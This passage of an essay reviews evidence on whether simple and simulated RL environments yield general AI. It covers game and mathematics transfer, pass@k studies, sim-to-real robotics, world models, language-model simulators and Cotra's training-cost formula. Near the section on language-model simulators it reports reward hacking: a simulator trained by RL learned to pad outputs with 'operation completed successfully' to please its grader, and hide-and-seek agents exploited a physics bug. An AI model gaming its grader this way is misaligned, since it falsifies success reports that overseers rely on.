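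Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat MM-Eureka, a model trained by RL on mathematics, by 28.7 points on geometry. The lead comes from one of the two geometry tests, where MM-Eureka scored 3.8%. On the other, MM-Eureka was slightly ahead, with 53.1% against 51.0%. Since MM-Eureka could answer about half the questions on a similar test, its 3.8% is probably due to something other than weak geometry, such as the format of its answers.

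In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used many more games and made a fairer comparison. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, including puzzles, mazes and arcade games, all shown as grids of text symbols. They trained two more copies of the model with the same method, one on 100 mathematics problems and the other on 100 programming problems. They then tested all the copies on the same 3,100 short puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate problems in areas such as algebra, graphs and visual patterns.

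The original model solved 56.0% of the puzzles. Training on games raised this to 63.5%, on mathematics to 62.3% and on programming to 59.0%. The games' lead over mathematics is small and comes from one training run of each kind, so another set of runs might reverse it. The mathematics training also used only a hundred problems, which is very few by the standards of RL training.

The gains disappeared on tests that were less like puzzles. On contest mathematics problems, the game-trained model scored 78.4%, against 78.6% for the original. On two sets of real software bugs, one score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% and the other rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

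A result in *REASONING GYM* (2025), the paper that introduced the puzzle collection, suggests one reason for this pattern. A model trained on the collection's game puzzles remained poor at them, but its algebra score rose by 21.8 points. Skill at the games can't explain the gain, because the model never acquired it. The model may have learned habits that help with any short puzzle, such as checking its work or finishing with a properly formatted answer.

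### Training on mathematics and code

An environment for mathematics can be extremely simple. The model receives a problem, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, and a program compares that answer with the correct one. For code, the program runs a set of tests on the model's code.

This training works well on the subject practised. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, examined models from several groups and also trained their own. In one run, training on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems raised the share the model solved on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%. Another group's model, trained for competition mathematics, started out nearly 30 points ahead of its base model.

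Training transfers less reliably to other subjects. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on logic puzzles often improved mathematics but had inconsistent effects on programming. Training on programming helped some other subjects and hurt others. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on logic problems reached about 97% on a logic test, while models trained on other subjects mostly levelled off at around 30%. Later training could also undo earlier gains. A model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science than one trained only on science.

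These studies mostly found improvement on tasks similar to those the model had practised, as the hard paths hypothesis would predict, with some surprising exceptions. But they used small models and short training runs, so they can't rule out much broader transfer in training runs as large as a leading developer's.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A model that answers more questions correctly after RL may have learned something new or become more reliable at something it could already do. Yue and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

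Suppose a base model solves a certain problem on 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1, the chance of success in a single attempt, is 2%, but its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is 99%. If RL raises pass@1 to 60%, pass@256 hardly changes. If RL teaches the model to solve a problem it could never solve before, both should rise.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual mathematics. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In the run on 2,000 problems, the share solved within 256 attempts fell as the share solved in one attempt rose. RL had made the model's usual approaches more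 reliable, but had apparently made some of its rare correct ones even rarer.

A model with hundreds of attempts could hit on the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 they checked. The programming results followed the same pattern, and luck is even less likely to explain them because a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

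By contrast, a model trained to imitate the worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat its base model however many attempts each had. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current RL on checkable problems stays within what the model learned in pretraining. They leave open whether much longer training, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction would take RL further.

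Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, report a counterexample. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on four kinds of logic puzzle, with no mathematics, and tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems. The original model solved 16% of the problems with 32 attempts at each. It solved almost none of the puzzles, which left RL little to reinforce, so the researchers first trained it to imitate puzzle solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model. This raised its mathematics score to 23%. Ordinary RL on the puzzles raised it to 29%, and RL with a bonus for unusual but correct solutions raised it to 36%.

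The bonus addressed the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had observed. After ordinary RL, the model proposed tentative ideas about 70% less often on the mathematics problems and abandoned failed approaches about 80% less often. With the bonus, it did both more often again.

Maniparambil and colleagues take the result as evidence that RL can expand the set of problems a model can solve. The rise from 16% to 36% is weaker evidence than it appears, because seven of the twenty points came from imitating a stronger model, which Yue and colleagues agree can add abilities. Ordinary RL accounts for only six more points, or six problems. Also, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal problems the original model can solve only rarely.

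*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its starting point, here by using a curriculum, which usually means training on easier problems before harder ones. Starting with easier problems would make sense, since a model trained with RL learns nothing from problems it always fails.

The distinction between new and existing abilities is also less sharp than it sounds, because whether a base model "can" solve a problem depends on how many attempts we allow. Yue and colleagues point out that even a program that typed at random would produce a correct proof given enough attempts.

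Long tasks make this especially important. If a job has 100 steps that all have to go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one job in 38,000. At 99% per step, it will finish more than a third of them. RL that produced this improvement would only have made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but anyone using it would say that it had gained a new ability. The original model would almost never have finished the job even once in 256 attempts.

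### Text as the rich environment

In every experiment since 2025 described here, the model had learned from text before it trained in the simple environment. Qwen already knew algebra, and poker at most taught it to use that knowledge more carefully. Maniparambil and colleagues likewise attribute their model's gains to better searching and checking, and they deliberately started with a model that knew a lot of mathematics.

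Human writing can play this role because it covers so many situations, in texts such as repair manuals, court judgments, chess commentaries and physics textbooks. Text is not strictly an environment, since the model's predictions don't affect what comes next. But it did much of what Ngo hoped a good environment would do, because it contained a huge variety of problems and training on it rewarded methods that worked on many of them.

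In the SPIRAL table, the same three games added about ten points to the Qwen base models but two points or less to the models that had already had further training. So the improvement depended on the starting model as well as the games, and we can't conclude that a network with random weights would improve similarly. Hide-and-seek is closer to a test of training from random weights, and its agents stayed fairly narrow.

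This doesn't refute the hard paths hypothesis, since text may be one of the rare environments that work.

Still, text was already available in enormous quantities, and nobody had written it to train AI. Developers did not have to search through thousands of candidate environments to find it. If good environments are extremely rare, they were very lucky that such an obvious one worked.

However, text is not a random sample of all possible environments, because generally intelligent beings wrote it. The success of pretraining therefore tells us little about how often intelligence would arise in simulated worlds that contain no human knowledge.

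We also couldn't refute the hypothesis if we counted every environment that worked as one of the rare ones. A fairer test would train several large networks from random weights on very different things, such as nature videos, simulated ecosystems and generated games, without any human writing. If several of them became general, easy paths would look common. The hide-and-seek experiment was far too small to settle this, and the language-model experiments all began with text.

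A forecaster may not need the answer. If text has already provided most of the generality, timing depends on whether fairly simple RL environments can supply the rest.

### Proofs and research work in 2026

The most impressive results for simple environments are in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a rival model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

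Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from the same month, reported much less favorable results. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. No program can check work like this exactly, so Epoch's staff graded it by hand.

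The two results may mean that RL makes models excellent at tasks where a program can check the answer, but that little of this skill transfers to messier work. We can't tell from either result what the environments contributed.

The proofs don't isolate the effect of RL on mathematics, because too many other things changed at once. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, RL and alignment together, and Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis. An exact checker also helps after training, because a system can make a thousand attempts and keep the one that passes. Even if RL on mathematics had improved every other skill as much as it improved mathematics, we should expect the most spectacular results where such a checker exists.

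Epoch's tasks differ from mathematics problems in several ways besides lacking a checker. For instance, their goals may be vaguer, and they may depend more on knowing what colleagues need. Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on its index of benchmarks. That gap could come from the environments each company used, the text in pretraining or almost any other part of the process.

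To measure the effect of the environment, a developer would have to train copies of one pretrained model in different environments, keep everything else the same, and test all the copies on the same real work. Creus Castanyer and colleagues came close to this on a small scale, but they tested only the game-trained copy on real software, and it did not clearly improve.

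## How closely a simulation must match the world

An agent trained on games may do badly at office work because the games had little to do with offices, but even an agent trained in a simulated office can do badly if real offices behave differently. Every simulation is inaccurate in many ways, but only some of the inaccuracies make the agent perform worse in the real world.

Suppose a program that plans delivery routes assumes that every road is 20% slower than it is. Its arrival times are all wrong, but it still picks the fastest route, because slowing every road equally doesn't change how the routes rank. A second program has every speed right but treats a closed bridge as open, so it sends drivers on routes they can't complete.

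How closely a simulation must match the world depends on the task. A mistake matters when it changes which action is best. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes a five-fingered robotic hand that learned in simulation to grasp objects by touch. Simulating touch accurately takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used an approximation based on distances. The skills still worked on a real hand without further training. The same approximation might be useless for judging whether a peach is ripe.

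### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in RL theory, bounds how much a simulation's errors can distort an agent's expected reward. In RL theory, later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. With a *discount factor* γ of 0.99, a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay, so the agent in effect looks about 100 steps ahead. With γ at 0.999, it looks about 1,000 steps ahead. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 or 1,000 in these examples.

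Suppose the simulation has the right rewards but slightly wrong probabilities for what happens next. For any state, we can add up the differences between the simulated and true probabilities of every possible next state, ignoring their signs. Call the largest such total ε. In the standard form that Lobel and Parr (2024) give in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, a policy's expected total in the simulation differs from its expected total in reality by at most

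γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error can occur at every step, and the other because each error can affect all later rewards.

Suppose ε is 0.001, which is a small error. It has this value if a cup slips from a robot's grip on one step in 2,000 but the simulated cup never slips (0.0005 for slipping plus 0.0005 for not slipping). At a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 4.95, or about 5% of the maximum total. At 0.999, it is 499.5, or about 50%.

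Lobel and Parr show that the standard proof overstates the damage because it counts some of the probability of going wrong more than once. Their corrected limits are 4.7% and 33%. No proof can lower these further, because they also construct an example that reaches them. In the simulation, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In reality, it has a one-in-2,000 chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. After 1,000 steps, the chance that it is still receiving any reward is about 61%.

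This is a worst case, and most errors do less harm. A robot that drops a cup can usually pick it up again. Some errors make a task look too easy and others make it look too hard, so they partly cancel. A simulation can also get the expected total badly wrong without changing which action is best, as with the slow roads. But an agent trained in a simulation chooses actions that work there, including any that work only because of the simulation's errors. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy for the simulation can fall short of the best policy for reality by up to twice the limit.

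General AI would have to act over much longer periods. For an agent that looks 100,000 steps ahead, the same ε of 0.001 gives a limit of 98% of the maximum, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing. The agent might still do well, but only if the simulation's errors happened to be harmless or someone had made it accurate where it mattered. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) recommends working on accuracy where it matters. It argues that since nobody can tighten the limit, improvements have to come from changing what developers train a simulator to get right.

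### What a capable agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate picture of the world, so it can't avoid the problem by learning good habits instead.

In their theorem, a goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. Suppose that on every such goal, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. Then someone who could see only which actions the agent chooses could work out the probability P of each result of each action, with an error of at most

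√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, its choices are enough to estimate the probability of a 50-50 event to within 10 percentage points. With up to 10,001 sub-goals, the estimate is accurate to within one point. The proof gives the agent goals that it can reach in either of two incompatible ways, and its choice shows which way it treats as more likely to succeed.

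The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their world, and to less general agents. But Richens and colleagues show that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned anything about these probabilities. A competent agent may also know very little about rare events.

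The theorem implies that a competent agent must have certain knowledge, but it doesn't restrict where that knowledge comes from. Suppose a simulation is wrong about how glue dries. An agent trained in it that is good at long repair jobs involving glue must have learned how glue really dries from something else, such as text, videos or real glue. A pretrained model therefore needs to learn less from its simulation than a network with random weights does. An agent can also start a job without knowing some facts and learn them as it works.

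### Training in thousands of wrong simulations

In *domain randomization*, developers vary the details of a simulation at random so that the agent can't rely on any particular value. If the variation is wide enough, the real world should look to the agent like one more version of the simulation.

The best-known example is a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI, which Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) describe in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the hand had to turn them without dropping it. The training went as follows:

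1. The researchers built a simulated hand and cube. They measured the real hand carefully to set the starting values, but for the cube they only wanted a plausible match.
2. Training began in this single simulation.
3. From time to time, a program set one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. If the policy did well, the program widened the range. If it did badly, the program narrowed it.
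4. New training episodes drew their properties at random from the current ranges. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (it is 9.8 on Earth) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.
5. The researchers ran the policy on the real hand with no further training.

The policy had a memory, so it could adjust to the cube it was holding. In simulated tests, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and flips slowed down again when the researchers wiped its memory. After the policy had handled a cube for a few seconds, a second network could usually predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

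Akkaya and colleagues measured the benefit on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to as many as 50 target positions in a row. A policy trained with fixed, hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 positions in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with expanding ranges averaged slightly fewer in simulation, 40.5, but many more on the real hand, 13.3, so a policy's score in simulation was a poor guide to its score in reality. Much longer training with expanding ranges raised the averages to 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand.

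The Rubik's Cube was harder. Using sensors inside the cube, the best policy got through half of a full scramble in six trials out of ten and all of it in two. When it had to estimate the positions of the faces from cameras instead, it got through half in two trials and all of it in none.

Randomizing a simulation's properties can make up for a lot of inaccuracy, but only in the properties that someone has thought to vary. Even with randomization, Akkaya and colleagues got significantly better performance after they corrected how the simulated finger joints moved together.

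### Robots trained in simulation since 2025

Few robotics papers report success rates for the same policy in simulation and in reality. *DexSim2Real* (2026) does so for ordinary randomization and for its own method, which adjusts the randomization using an AI model's feedback on how realistic the simulation looks. *Zero-HLM* (2026) does so for a humanoid robot. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on a real robot that differed from the simulated ones.

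| Study and task | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| *DexSim2Real*, picking and placing, ordinary randomization | 93.2% | 71.5% |
| *DexSim2Real*, picking and placing, its own method | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| *DexSim2Real*, stacking, ordinary randomization | 88.5% | 58.3% |
| *DexSim2Real*, stacking, its own method | 93.1% | 85.7% |
| *Zero-HLM*, one humanoid task | 39% | 35% |
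| Tang and colleagues, lifting objects and aligning blocks | 75% | 60% |

Other results are lower. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five policies succeeded in 25% of trials on a real arm, with rates ranging from 40% for putting a banana on a plate to 10% for hanging a mug on a rack. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of 35%. The policies in both papers learned by imitating simulated demonstrations instead of through RL, but they faced the same gap between simulation and reality.

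A policy trained in simulation can score low on a real robot because the task itself is hard. *Zero-HLM* trained a humanoid policy on 100 simulated demonstrations, and it succeeded 35% of the time. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded 40% of the time, so the task was hard even with real data. To find which part of the simulation was at fault, the paper also replaced the simulated camera images with real ones while keeping the simulated movements. The movements transferred, but the mismatch between real and simulated images was an important limitation.

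Tang and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant to general AI because they started with a general-purpose language model instead of a specialised robot controller. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, takes camera images as input, reasons in words and outputs the next position for the robot's gripper. Ordinary control software moves the arm there. Training used no demonstrations, and the reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

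On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a one-armed robot, training raised the model's success rate from 1.6% to 74.4%. Tang and colleagues then trained it on two tasks with a simulated two-armed robot: lifting an object by 10 centimetres, and pushing three blocks into a straight row with a set square. They tested it on the same tasks with a real two-armed robot of a different make, and it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials. The version trained only on LIBERO succeeded in 7, and the original model in none.

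The trained model also succeeded 57.4% of the time when the researchers put it in a familiar simulated scene but asked for a different task. π0.5, a policy trained by imitation, had earlier scored 0.75% on the same test because it tended to carry out whatever task it had learned in that scene.

With only thirty trials, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The tasks were simple, the model took several seconds before each move, and its success depended heavily on how well the prompt described the robot.

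The transfer probably worked partly because the control software handled the motors. The model never had to learn exactly how they respond, so the simulation could be wrong about them without much harm. *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026) divides the work in the same way for pushing and turning objects. Its policy trained with a simplified, abstract robot and learned where to make contact, while a separate controller worked out the movements. On real hardware, it succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials on most tasks, compared with 35% for a policy that controlled everything itself.

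### Simulators learned from video

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary simulation by hand. They can instead train a neural network to predict what an agent will observe after each action, then let the agent practise on the predictions. Such a network is one kind of *world model*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that the term is ambiguous and adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. Genie 3, a well-known world model that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, turns a written description into a scene a user can move around in.

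*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how an agent called Dreamer 4 is trained. A world model first learns from videos and the actions recorded with them. The developers then add a policy and a network that predicts rewards, and train the policy by RL on episodes the world model generates. Because each predicted frame feeds into the next prediction, small mistakes can accumulate, and part of Dreamer 4's training is designed to prevent this.

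Several groups have used world models to improve robot policies and then tested the policies on real robots. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), RL with feedback from a world model raised average success on four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. In *WoVR* (2026), it raised one policy's average success by 22.3 points. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) reports a smaller improvement on lifting a bottle, where average progress through the task rose from 10% to between 25% and 30%.

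Learned simulators can outperform hand-written ones. *World-Gymnast* (2026) compared RL in a video world model with RL in a conventional simulator, and policies trained in the world model succeeded more often on a real robot in three of four tasks. One plausible reason is that a model trained on real footage produces realistic images. Unrealistic images were the weak point of the simulation in *Zero-HLM*. But when *WorldArena 2.0* tested policies in a conventional simulator, those trained in that simulator beat those trained in any of seven world models. This is unsurprising, since they were tested in the same environment they were trained in.

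However, these world models improved policies that already had some ability, and *World-Gymnast* notes that RL needs a reasonably competent policy to start from. The world models also need the right kind of footage. In *WorldSample* (2026), a general video model performed poorly on the target robot until the researchers adapted it. They then trained on a mix of the model's generated experience and practice on the real robot. Average success over five tasks reached 82%, compared with 56% for an established method of training on real robots.

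### Language models that play the environment

For an agent that works with text, a language model can be the simulator. The agent types a command, and the language model writes what the computer would have displayed. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduced one such system, DreamGym, which reasons step by step about each action's result and reward. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, DreamGym did over 30% better than every method it was compared with. In environments where ordinary RL was already practical, DreamGym matched its results using only simulated interactions.

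The most detailed study is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), which trained language models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including command lines, phones and search engines, using more than ten million recorded interactions. Another AI model compared the simulated responses with real ones and scored them out of 100. The larger model averaged 58.7, slightly above GPT-5.4, and scored 68.5 on software engineering but only 37.8 on web search, where no other model did better. Unlike a command's output, which usually follows from the files and the code, a search result depends on what is on the web that day.

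The team then trained agents inside the simulator and tested them on real tasks. Practice in 4,000 simulated office-style environments raised an agent's scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. These gains depended on the quality of the simulator. When the team used a general-purpose model instead, one score rose by 1.3 points and the other did not rise.

Training in a simple simulation didn't help agents that call software tools. Their score on Tool Decathlon, a test covering 32 applications, fell from 32.4 to 31.5. The simulator had to make up too much, such as the contents of a database the agent was querying. The score rose to 36.1 when the simulator was given written instructions that described the hidden contents and specified when to return errors or incomplete results.

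The largest gain was in web search, where the simulator was least accurate. The team had the simulator generate fictional worlds, such as one with a ranking of smartphone models for 2029, and agents practised finding facts in them. An agent's score on a real search test rose from 34.0 to 50.3. A copy trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same early part of training.

Almost every fact in the fictional worlds was false, but this did no harm because the agent was learning how to search. The agent could not answer from memory, and the simulator was designed to leave the full answer out of its search summaries, so the agent learned to open the pages. It went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the agent with the live search engine went down to 1.5. The simulation is an extreme case of task-relative fidelity, because it taught good search habits despite its false facts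 and partly because it differed from a real search engine. The comparison with live search covers only 60 training steps, though, so it doesn't show which method would do better with longer training.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, mentions a similar case in which RL in a simulated office environment outperformed RL in the real one. It also describes a recurring problem called *hallucination drift*. As an agent explores, it reaches situations that were not in the simulator's training data, and the simulated responses then stop resembling any real environment.

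RL makes this worse because it strengthens any behaviour that earns a reward, including behaviour that works only because of a mistake in the simulation. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, for example, exploited such a mistake to "surf" on boxes. When the Qwen Team used RL to train the simulator itself, the simulator began to fill its outputs with phrases like "operation completed successfully", because the AI model that graded them gave such phrases higher scores. An agent trained in that simulator might have learned to treat its failed actions as successful. One partial remedy is to store the environment's state in a real database, which keeps the records consistent.

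### Flexible physical interaction

Ngo expected some features, including flexible physical interaction, to be hard to build into an environment. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* points out that even the best video games of 2020 were far from allowing such interaction.

The robot results only partly show how closely a simulation must match the world. Robots trained in simulation can now lift, push, stack and pour, but these experiments come nowhere near the range of a person in a workshop, who can also open a paint tin with a screwdriver or stop a table wobbling with a folded receipt. Video world models look more promising than hand-written simulators because nobody has to program how paper folds. So far, though, they have succeeded on only a few tasks at a time, using footage that suits the robot.

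Still, the difficulty may matter less than Ngo feared. Tang and colleagues asked their robot to choose a reagent that would show whether a solution was alkaline. It picked phenolphthalein over iodine and ethanol, and the solution turned pink. The robot had learned chemistry from pretraining and how to move things from simulations. This was a single demonstration with a detailed prompt, so it doesn't show how often the robot would succeed. But if pretraining can supply most of the flexible thinking, a simulation only has to be good enough to teach physical skills.

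### Systems that nobody knows how to simulate

Physicists know the laws that govern a falling block, so a simulation of one is inaccurate only if programmers take shortcuts or measure the block badly. Nobody has comparable laws for a human body, a company or an election. However much computation a developer had, they could not accurately simulate how patients will respond to a new type of drug, because no one yet knows how they will respond.

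The methods that worked for robots and search help much less here. Domain randomization works if the real system's properties fall within the range of variation, but for a poorly understood disease, researchers may not know which properties to vary. A learned simulator needs records of the system's behaviour. A network can learn to predict part of a system, as AlphaFold did for the shapes of proteins, but only after scientists have collected enough measurements. A language model simulating a patient could draw only on what people have already written. Unlike an agent learning to search, which could train on fictional facts, an agent learning which drugs work would need true ones.

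Societies are also complicated to simulate because people react to what others do. A trading strategy that would have made money last year may stop working once others copy it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes a similar point about running a company, which depends on an advantage over competitors who may be using the same AI.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate with Cotra, Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. They discuss self-driving cars, agents that book travel and other systems that must cope with unusual situations. Narayanan thinks AI can learn to handle these situations, but will often have to learn by doing real tasks in real organisations. Developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be guinea pigs while a system still makes mistakes. Some mistakes also do more damage than others,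 since a shopping agent can spend someone's money on the wrong thing, while a flawed research summary does little harm.

Cotra asks whether training on games, code and other simulated tasks could transfer well enough to remove most of the need for real data on each job. Perhaps ten million practice runs on video games would cut the number of real examples needed to become a lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. Cotra also doubts that reliability requires training on huge numbers of real cases. Current models may mainly lack a few general abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from little data, and a model that gained these could then fix its own reliability problems. Cotra worries that companies could develop such models almost entirely through simulation and internal use, so that the public sees few warning signs. Cotra would much prefer that AI need a lot of real data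 for each job, because harms would then appear first in smaller forms.

They largely agree on what evidence would settle the matter. Narayanan accepts that truly convincing simulations, or strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, would count against the speed limit. The most persuasive experiment would be to develop, purely or mostly in a lab, any real-world ability such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

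The results of 2026 move the evidence somewhat toward Cotra. Tang and colleagues' robot learned a real-world ability entirely in simulation, and the Qwen Team's agents learned to search the real web by training in fictional worlds. But a robot that fails in 12 of 30 trials is far too unreliable for most jobs, and neither result involved clients, patients or expensive mistakes. Cotra's argument is strongest for AI research itself, because much of that work is writing and testing code, and an experiment on a computer gives the true answer without any simulation. Narayanan's argument is strongest where the answer comes slowly and only from the outside world. If a lawsuit takes two years, a model that needs ten thousand lawsuits could in principle take part in all of them at once, and its mistakes would harm far fewer clients than if it needed ten million, but it would still take two years to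 see which of its arguments had worked.

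## Cotra's training-cost formula and its assumption of cheap environments

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the full version of the draft report, estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when a developer could afford it. To count as transformative, a system has to make economic growth ten times faster. As Cotra explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, the world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25. The forecast is mostly about obstacles that more chips can remove, unlike the wait for a two-year lawsuit to finish.

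The forecast combines four estimates: the computation needed with the methods of 2020, how fast better algorithms will reduce that amount, how fast computation will get cheaper, and how much developers will spend on it. The forecast could be wrong if running environments adds a lot to the computation needed, or if suitable environments don't exist by the time the computation is affordable. Cotra's formula leaves out the computation used to run environments, and Cotra mentions a possible shortage of environments as a further adjustment but doesn't estimate it.

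### How the formula works

Developers train a model by running it through a large amount of experience, so the training cost is the number of seconds of experience multiplied by the cost of running the model for one second. Cotra counts in *subjective seconds*, meaning seconds at human speed. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets through a thousand subjective seconds in one second of clock time.

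The formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second.
- H is the *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement.
- P is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model.
- K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model.

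The model needs K × P^α data points, each lasting H seconds. Cotra mostly uses an α of about 0.8, based on how the language models of the time improved with more data. With that value, a model with ten times as many weights needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

Cotra bases F on the human brain, which performs 1e15 FLOP per second in Cotra's central estimate. Cotra assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, because the network designs of 2020 seemed somewhat less efficient than the brain, so F is about 1e16. Networks of that era performed between 0.1 and 1,000 operations per weight per subjective second. Cotra chooses a ratio of about 30, which makes P about 3e14.

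Cotra was least sure of H, and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A model learning to predict text gets feedback almost immediately, from the next word. A model that answers customer service calls might need feedback on a whole call, which still takes only a few minutes. Judging how well a model learns could take much longer, because a developer who wants to know which of two models is better at mastering an unfamiliar skill has to let both try to master one.

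Cotra thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and that developers would have to train it specifically for this, which is called *meta-learning*. Natural selection improved animals' ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years, so Cotra's starting guess for H in meta-learning was also months or years.

There may be shortcuts. People can reward behaviour that they expect to help later, as parents do with homework. A model can build long chains of reasoning from short steps that it practises separately. Some long-term skills may also need few examples. A typical game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's agent played strongly with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its excellent fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

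These shortcuts could greatly change the answer. Suppose that 80% of the training data goes to skills that take one second to judge, 80% of the remainder to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is then about 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years.

### Six anchors

Cotra uses six biological comparisons, or anchors, and weights each by the probability that it best describes the minimum computation needed. The figures assume 2020 algorithms.

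| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, multiplied by about 1,000 and then adjusted upward | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | The formula, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | The formula, with only as many weights as the human genome has bytes (7.5e8) and H from 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
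| Medium-horizon network | The formula, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The formula, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation by animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

With a horizon of one year, the central values of F, P, K and α multiply to about 2e38 FLOP, close to the reported median for the long-horizon network. For the short-horizon network, the central values give about 2e32 FLOP, twenty times the reported median. The results can differ because Cotra combined wide ranges for the inputs instead of multiplying single numbers.

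Cotra gives the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because companies could nearly have afforded it already. She reasoned that if 1e24 or 1e25 FLOP were enough, somebody would probably have trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic impact. She gives the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expected the shortcuts to shorten a horizon of months to hours or days. At her 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the medium-horizon anchor's median would have cost $300 quadrillion, so the forecast date depends heavily on how fast costs fall.

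### A model that learns new video games

Cotra works through a smaller example, a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People take hours to learn to play a new game well, and Cotra sets H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The model is larger than the equivalent of a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with F at 1e11 FLOP per second and P at 3e9 weights. K is 1,700. The calculation goes:

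1. 3e9 to the power of 0.8 is about 3.8e7.
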